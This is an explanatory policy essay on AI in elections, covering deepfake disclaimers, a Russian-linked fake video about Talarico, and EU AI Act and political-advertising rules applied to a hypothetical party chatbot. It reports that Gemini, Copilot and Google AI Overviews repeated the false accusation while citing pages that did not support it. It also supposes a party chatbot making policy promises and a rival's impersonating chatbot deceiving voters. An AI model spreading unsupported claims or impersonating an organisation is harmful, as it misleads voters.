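The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants added AI disclaimers to a mixture of real and fake videos and tested how voters responded. According to FiftyPlusOne's summary, voters were significantly more distrustful of videos with a disclaimer and more sceptical of their message. They also paid closer attention when the disclaimer was noticeable. But Daniel Schiff, a Purdue University professor who has studied thousands of deepfakes, told Reuters that research suggests disclaimers do not effectively prevent false advertisements from persuading people.

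Both can be right, because a label can weaken an advertisement without cancelling its effect. The bias warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment weakened ChatGPT's influence in this way, though a warning about a chatbot's politics is not the same as a notice that a scene is fake. The results may also differ because experimenters can make sure that people see a disclaimer, while campaigns have an incentive to keep it from being noticed. KWBU's *Texans grapple with AI campaign ads, and what they say about candidates* (2026) reports that studies find people are uncomfortable with AI advertisements but tend to believe that humans made them.

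The foundation's mixture of real and fake videos also suggests that a disclaimer could lead people to doubt things that are true, if it lowers trust in whatever carries it. Viewers who noticed "AI GENERATED" beside the synthetic Talarico might have concluded that the committee had made up his posts, while those who knew the posts were real might have assumed that the praise was real too. The label described how the committee made the video, but not which words were Talarico's. A more useful notice would have read, "Talarico wrote these posts in 2013 and 2021. He did not say the comments between them."

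A Michigan advertisement shows that a bigger label would not solve this. It stated in writing and aloud that its makers had used AI. It also depicted Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, playing a board game with cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". The group behind the advertisement told CNN that they based it on his public statements and on records about his associates. A viewer who heard the whole notice still could not tell which cards, if any, reflected something El-Sayed had said.

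Labels may even encourage the practice, because adding a line of faint text takes little effort and lets a campaign's lawyers say that it told viewers the truth. In a survey of political consultants, 68% of those who work for Republicans and 56% of those who work for Democrats thought an advertisement made entirely with AI was ethical if it disclosed this. Without disclosure, the figures were 20% and 11%. The Wesleyan Media Project found that campaigns and outside groups had spent $137 million on 220 AI-generated advertisements by 11 October, with most of the money coming from the Republican side.

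### The Russian video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a probably AI-generated video on X falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in a day before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for videos of fake whistleblowers. The group had made a similar false accusation against Minnesota governor Tim Walz in 2024.

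This video used an invented accuser, a supposed student, rather than faking Talarico's own speech, so laws that protect a candidate's face and voice would apply poorly to it. It appeared within the 30-day period when Texas bans deceptive deepfakes, but a Texas prosecutor is unlikely to be able to put a Russian operative on trial. It carried no sponsor's name or label, and no disclosure law could have made its makers add them. Viewers of the NRSC's advertisement could tell who was responsible for it.

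The next morning, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim when users asked about it. The AI Overview at the top of Google's search results also repeated it, citing pages that did not mention the matter. A voter who distrusted the video and asked a chatbot to check it could have ended up believing it. The Council on Foreign Relations blames a "data void", a period when a claim is online but reliable sources have not yet covered it.

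Chatbots do better once reliable sources exist. In August, Huo (2026) reported in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* on a test by NPR and NewsGuard in which popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods from China, Iran and Russia, and did so better than search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

This timing weakens one of Mendez's arguments against California's law. He relied on evidence that tools such as X's Community Notes and the chatbot Grok could correct deepfakes at scale without censorship. The Council on Foreign Relations did not name Grok among the chatbots that spread the accusation. But Gemini and Copilot, which many more voters might use to check a claim, spread it during the hours when a correction was most urgent. Google and Microsoft had announced safeguards for the midterms a month earlier. A chatbot could have avoided the mistake by telling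 users that the only source for the claim was an anonymous video posted the day before.

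## European Union rules applied to a party chatbot

The European Union regulates chatbots directly through its AI Act, and paid political messages through a separate regulation. Most of the American laws, by contrast, restrict deepfakes in advertisements and don't cover a chatbot that answers in text. Suppose the fictional Meadow Party, based in an EU country, fine-tunes a model on its members' speeches and puts it on its website as a chatbot called Ask Meadow. A rival later publishes an imitation to deceive voters, and the researchers who helped train the party's model release it to the public.

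### Which duties apply in December 2026

Article 50 of the AI Act divides disclosure duties between providers and deployers, though one organisation can be both. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and releases it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

| Duty | Who must comply | Position in December 2026 |
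|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | Provider | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Mark output so that software can detect it | Provider | In force since 2 August for new systems and 2 December for older ones |
| Label deepfakes | Deployer | In force since 2 August, but not for deepfakes made earlier |
| Label AI-generated text on matters of public interest | Deployer | In force since 2 August, with exceptions |
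| Meet the rules for high-risk systems | Mainly the provider | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |

The extra four months for older systems described by Faegre Drinker (2026) ended this week. The longer delay comes from the AI Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the law postponed the high-risk rules but did not change the substance of the transparency duties.

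The delay matters for a party chatbot because the AI Act classes a system as high-risk if its purpose is to influence how people vote. The Act exempts tools whose output voters never see, such as software for organising canvassers. Ask Meadow would probably be high-risk if the party built it to win votes. The high-risk rules require an appropriate level of accuracy, but Article 50 does not. Until December 2027, therefore, the Act requires the party to disclose that its chatbot is AI but not to ensure it describes the party's policies correctly. A chatbot released before that date can avoid the high-risk rules for longer, until its makers significantly change its design.

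### The party runs the chatbot

The most detailed reading of Article 50 is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Under the guidelines, an organisation that modifies an existing system with new training data and releases it under its own name becomes the provider of a new system. This describes the Meadow Party. It is less clear whether a party that only writes a prompt for a commercial chatbot is a provider, although it too may have had a system "developed" for it.

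As the provider, the party must design Ask Meadow so that voters learn they are dealing with AI by the start of their first conversation. The Act makes an exception where the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The Commission would allow that exception only where almost no doubt remains, so the party should not rely on it for a chatbot open to the general public.

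A line beside the text box such as "You are talking to an AI system" would normally be enough. Neither a sentence in the terms of use nor the word "assistant" by itself would be, so the Wisconsin bot that introduced itself as "a virtual assistant" might have needed a clearer notice in the EU. Ask Meadow must also identify itself as AI whenever a voter asks. The Commission accepts that people stop noticing warnings they see everywhere, and it considers one prominent notice sufficient for most chatbots. The party needs no notice if a press officer uses the model to draft replies, checks them properly and sends them herself.

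The party must also mark the chatbot's output in a form that software can read, and give people a way to check for the mark. It might use metadata attached to a file, or a watermark, which for text is a statistical pattern in the wording. The party can rely on marking built in by the model's supplier, but it remains responsible for ensuring that the marking complies with the law. Metadata disappear when a voter copies a reply into a message, and a watermark is hard to detect in a few sentences. The Act requires only what is technically feasible. Even a perfect mark would show that AI produced the words, but not that the Meadow Party's chatbot did, because the marking duty does not cover who made the content.

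If the party adds a video in which a synthetic version of its leader gives a speech, it also becomes a deployer and must label the video. The AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. This definition applies even if the leader consents and the party's intentions are honest. The Commission's examples include a video in which someone resembling a politician addresses an audience, and a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff.

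The Meadow Party can publish the video if it adds a label, whereas Brazil would ban the video even though the leader consented. The label must be hard to overlook, so the faint notice that ran through most of the synthetic Talarico video would probably not be enough. If viewers are likely to join partway through, the party should show the label again later.

The guidelines exempt synthetic voices that help people with disabilities communicate from machine-readable marking, provided the system doesn't change the meaning of what they want to say. This exemption would apply to a synthetic voice for Senator Brandt if illness had destroyed her own, but the guidelines do not state whether her speeches would still need a visible or audible deepfake label.

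### Text that somebody has checked

Typed text cannot be a deepfake under the AI Act. Article 50 has a narrower duty for AI-generated text that a deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, including politics. If the Meadow Party posts an AI-written article about rents, it must disclose that AI wrote it unless it meets two conditions:

- **Human review or editorial control.** Someone with relevant knowledge and the authority to change or reject the text has examined its substance and checked the facts. A spelling check does not count, and neither does a review by another AI system.
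- **Editorial responsibility.** A person or organisation takes legal responsibility for publishing the text. The guidelines add that the public should be able to find out who this is and how to contact them.

The party loses the exception if it has AI rewrite the substance of the article after the editor approves it. A press release that a model drafted and Brandt's office properly checked would need no label.

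These conditions are well designed, because a voter needs to know that somebody has checked a claim and takes responsibility for it. But they apply only to published text. Under the guidelines, a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it does not count as published. A reply from Ask Meadow to a tenant about rents is much the same. The party must therefore review or label its article on rents, but its chatbot can promise a three-year rent freeze to one tenant after another with only a general AI notice.

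A lawyer could argue that an answer the chatbot gives to everyone is in effect published, because the guidelines count people who see a text one after another as well as those who see it at the same time. The argument is stronger for a stored answer repeated word for word than for replies the chatbot generates anew each time.

### A rival imitates the party

A month before the election, a rival party launches its own "Ask Meadow" with the Meadow Party's logo. Users read in its replies that the party plans a new tax on family homes. Under Article 50, the rival must tell users they are talking to an AI and mark the output, just as the real party must. It could do both and still deceive voters, because the notice would not reveal who ran the chatbot.

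The AI Act's definition of a provider also fits this case awkwardly, because it covers those who release a system "under their own name or trademark" and the rival is using someone else's. The rival's lawyers could argue that it is therefore not a provider, though a court would be unlikely to let it escape its duties by lying about its identity.

The fake could comply with Article 50 and still be unlawful under other rules. The Meadow Party could turn to national laws on names, trademarks, defamation or election offences, which vary by country.

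The guidelines are stricter about AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or managing correspondence. An agent must disclose that it is AI and on whose behalf it is acting. If the rival's system wrote to voters on its own initiative, the rival would have to identify itself. Applying the same rule to every political chatbot would address impersonation far better than an AI notice does. However, Article 50 mentions only the AI notice, so a court might find that the Commission went beyond the text.

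If the rival also cloned the Meadow leader's voice, it would have to label the recordings as deepfakes. It could choose a label that did not spoil the work only if the recordings were evidently satire. This rule is less strict than the labelling rule for satire in the California law that Judge Mendez struck down.

The AI Act exempts individuals from the deployer's duties when their use is purely personal and non-professional. The Commission seems to have widened this exemption between its draft and final guidelines. heise online's *AI Transparency* reports that the draft required a label on privately made content that "can influence political opinion" once someone shared it on social platforms. The law firm William Fry, apparently describing the same draft, gave a deepfake criticising a local politician's decisions as an example of content that would not be exempt. The final guidelines list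 deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and share on social media among the exempt uses.

A volunteer who makes a fake video on the rival party's behalf is not exempt. But an authority cannot tell from an anonymous post whether its maker was working for a campaign. The exemption covers only deployers, so someone who released a fake Meadow chatbot to the public could still have a provider's duties.

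### Researchers release the model

The AI Act does not apply to a system that researchers develop and use only for scientific research. The Meadow researchers could therefore run an experiment with imitated debate answers, like the British one. Research ethics and data protection law would still apply. The exemption ends when they use the system for something else, such as a public website where voters can ask it questions.

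After that, their duties depend on what they release. If they publish only the model's parameters, Article 50 does not apply, because it covers complete systems and the parameters are only a component. The Commission encourages them to build in marking but does not require it. If they publish a working chatbot, they must comply with Article 50 even under a free, open-source licence.

A campaign that downloads the model's parameters and builds a chatbot from them becomes the chatbot's provider. This sensibly places the duties on whoever decides how to use the model, but it also means that nobody has to add a mark before a forger obtains the model.

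### Who paid for the message?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) is meant to let voters know who is behind a political message. It has applied in full since 10 October 2025.

The regulation's definition of political advertising covers preparing, placing, promoting or spreading a message by any means. The message must come from or on behalf of a political actor, such as a party, candidate or elected politician, or be "liable and designed" to influence a vote or legislation. It must also be something a person would normally be paid to provide, something an organisation produces in-house, or part of an advertising campaign. The definition excludes purely private or commercial messages and opinions expressed in a personal capacity.

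The sponsor is the person or organisation at whose request or on whose behalf someone prepares or publishes the advertisement. A draft of the European Commission's *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025) explains that someone who campaigns for a candidate can be a sponsor even if the candidate is not involved or aware. If a rival pays a company to promote its fake chatbot, the rival is the sponsor, whatever logo the chatbot uses, and would have to declare this truthfully to the company.

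Every advertisement needs a prominent label that identifies it as political, names the sponsor and whoever ultimately controls it, and gives the election concerned. The label must also disclose any targeting and lead to a transparency notice with further details:

- the sponsor's name, email address and, for an organisation, its place of establishment, as well as the payer's details if someone else paid
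- the dates on which the advertisement runs
- the money or other benefits that the companies involved received, how they calculated the total, and whether it came from public or private sources and from inside or outside the EU
- links to official information on how to vote, and a way to report a suspected breach
- any targeting based on personal data and, where feasible, how many people saw the advertisement

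The publisher must not run the advertisement if it cannot promptly fill in missing information. The notice has to disclose the use of AI to target an advertisement, but not the use of AI to write it. A paid Meadow chatbot would therefore need one notice identifying its sponsor and another disclosing that it uses AI.

### When a conversation counts as advertising

Whether a chatbot needs an advertising label depends mainly on whether the party pays someone outside to prepare or distribute its messages.

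| How voters reach Ask Meadow | Advertising label and transparency notice |
|---|---|
| Party staff built it and run it on the party's website | Not required, though the targeting rules apply |
| The party pays a company to text voters and let the chatbot reply | Required |
| The party pays a newspaper to carry the chatbot on its website | Required |
| A supporter shares a link to it without payment | Not required |

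Messages that the party produces in-house count as political advertising, but only for the targeting rules, according to the regulation's preamble. The preamble also excludes messages and phone calls that involve no advertising service. An unpaid tool such as Wahl.Chat, which no party ran, would probably fall outside the labelling rules too.

The American companies that text voters for a fee would clearly be covered if they worked for campaigns in the EU. The company that supplies the language model is harder to classify. The regulation excludes "purely ancillary" services, including computer services, provided they have no direct influence on an advertisement's content. A model that writes every sentence greatly influences the content, even if its supplier never deals with the party.

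The targeting rules could restrict party chatbots more than the labelling rules do. Suppose a tenant tells Ask Meadow about her rent and her dislike of the government. The party may use this information to choose which online advertisements to send her only if she explicitly consents to that use. Even with her consent, it may not profile her using her political opinions. US campaigns tailor later messages to what voters tell their chatbots, but a European party would struggle to do this under these rules. It is unclear whether the rules also cover a chatbot that adapts its next reply to what the voter has just typed.

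The maximum penalty is 6% of the sponsor's or service provider's annual income, budget or turnover. For a party with a budget of €2 million, that would be €120,000. Breaching Article 50 of the AI Act can lead to fines of up to €15 million, or 3% of worldwide turnover for a company if that is higher, with lower limits for small businesses.

### After Google and Meta withdrew

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertising in the EU before the regulation applied, and Meta announced the same in July 2025. Google objected that the definition of political advertising was too broad and that the rules created legal uncertainty, while Meta called the requirements unworkable. Neither company banned unpaid political posts.

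The Meadow Party therefore cannot buy advertisements for its chatbot on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube or Google Search. It can still post a link on its own Facebook page, and the regulation requires no label because nobody paid for the post. The rules still apply to newspapers, radio, billboards, paid influencers and texting companies. But parties now have a stronger reason to rely on free posts and their own chatbots, where voters get the least information about sponsors. New parties may suffer most because they have few followers and could previously buy an audience cheaply.

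The legislators expected the opposite effect on costs. They argued in the preamble that different national rules had discouraged companies from offering political advertising across borders, and that common rules would make it easier. This may be true for a small agency that works in several countries, but Google and Meta evidently decided that political advertising was not worth the trouble of complying.

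The civil society group Liberties (2025) told the European Commission that its draft guidance was unclear about messages that a party's employees write and post themselves, which is also the main uncertainty for a party chatbot. The Commission published its *Guidelines to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025) on 8 October 2025, two days before the rules took full effect. It has also set up an expert group of advertising companies to report on how the rules work in practice.

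### A fake withdrawal in Ireland

A few days before Ireland's presidential election on 24 October 2025, a Facebook video imitated a news bulletin from the national broadcaster, RTÉ. In it, a synthetic version of the candidate Catherine Connolly announced that she was withdrawing. Connolly, who was still running, complained to Ireland's Electoral Commission. The media regulator contacted Meta, which removed the video. Connolly later won the election.

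Article 50 did not yet apply. The advertising regulation applied, but its transparency rules do not cover unpaid posts. The media regulator reminded Meta of its duties under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections. This approach is useful in an emergency because the platform can remove a video before anyone knows who made it, and because the law covers deceptive content whether or not its maker used AI.

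Article 50 would now require a campaign that made such a video to label it, but someone who forges a candidate's withdrawal is unlikely to comply. National authorities can investigate complaints from anyone and impose fines, which may deter companies and parties with a reputation and money to lose. But the authorities are unlikely to identify an anonymous forger in the last three days of a campaign.

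A fake Ask Meadow on its own website would be harder to remove than a Facebook video, because Meta could only take down links to it.

### Denmark's proposal to require consent

Denmark has proposed a law that would forbid sharing realistic, digitally generated imitations of a person's physical characteristics, such as their face or voice, without that person's consent. The government announced a cross-party agreement to amend copyright law in June 2025 and published a draft that summer, with a planned start date of 31 March 2026. The protection would last until 50 years after the person's death, with exceptions for satire and parody.

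Under this proposal, Connolly could have objected to the video simply because she had not agreed to it, and labelling the video would not have made it lawful. A politician who wanted an AI version of herself could still authorise one. The proposal would also let people act against imitations outside election campaigns, when many American deepfake laws do not apply.

Consent could be hard to establish in a case like Jair Bolsonaro's. The exception for satire would also lead to disputes, as it has in the United States. Because the draft protects physical characteristics, it would not help Senator Brandt against a chatbot that imitated her only in writing. The Meadow Party has no face or voice to protect, so it could not use this right against the fake Ask Meadow.
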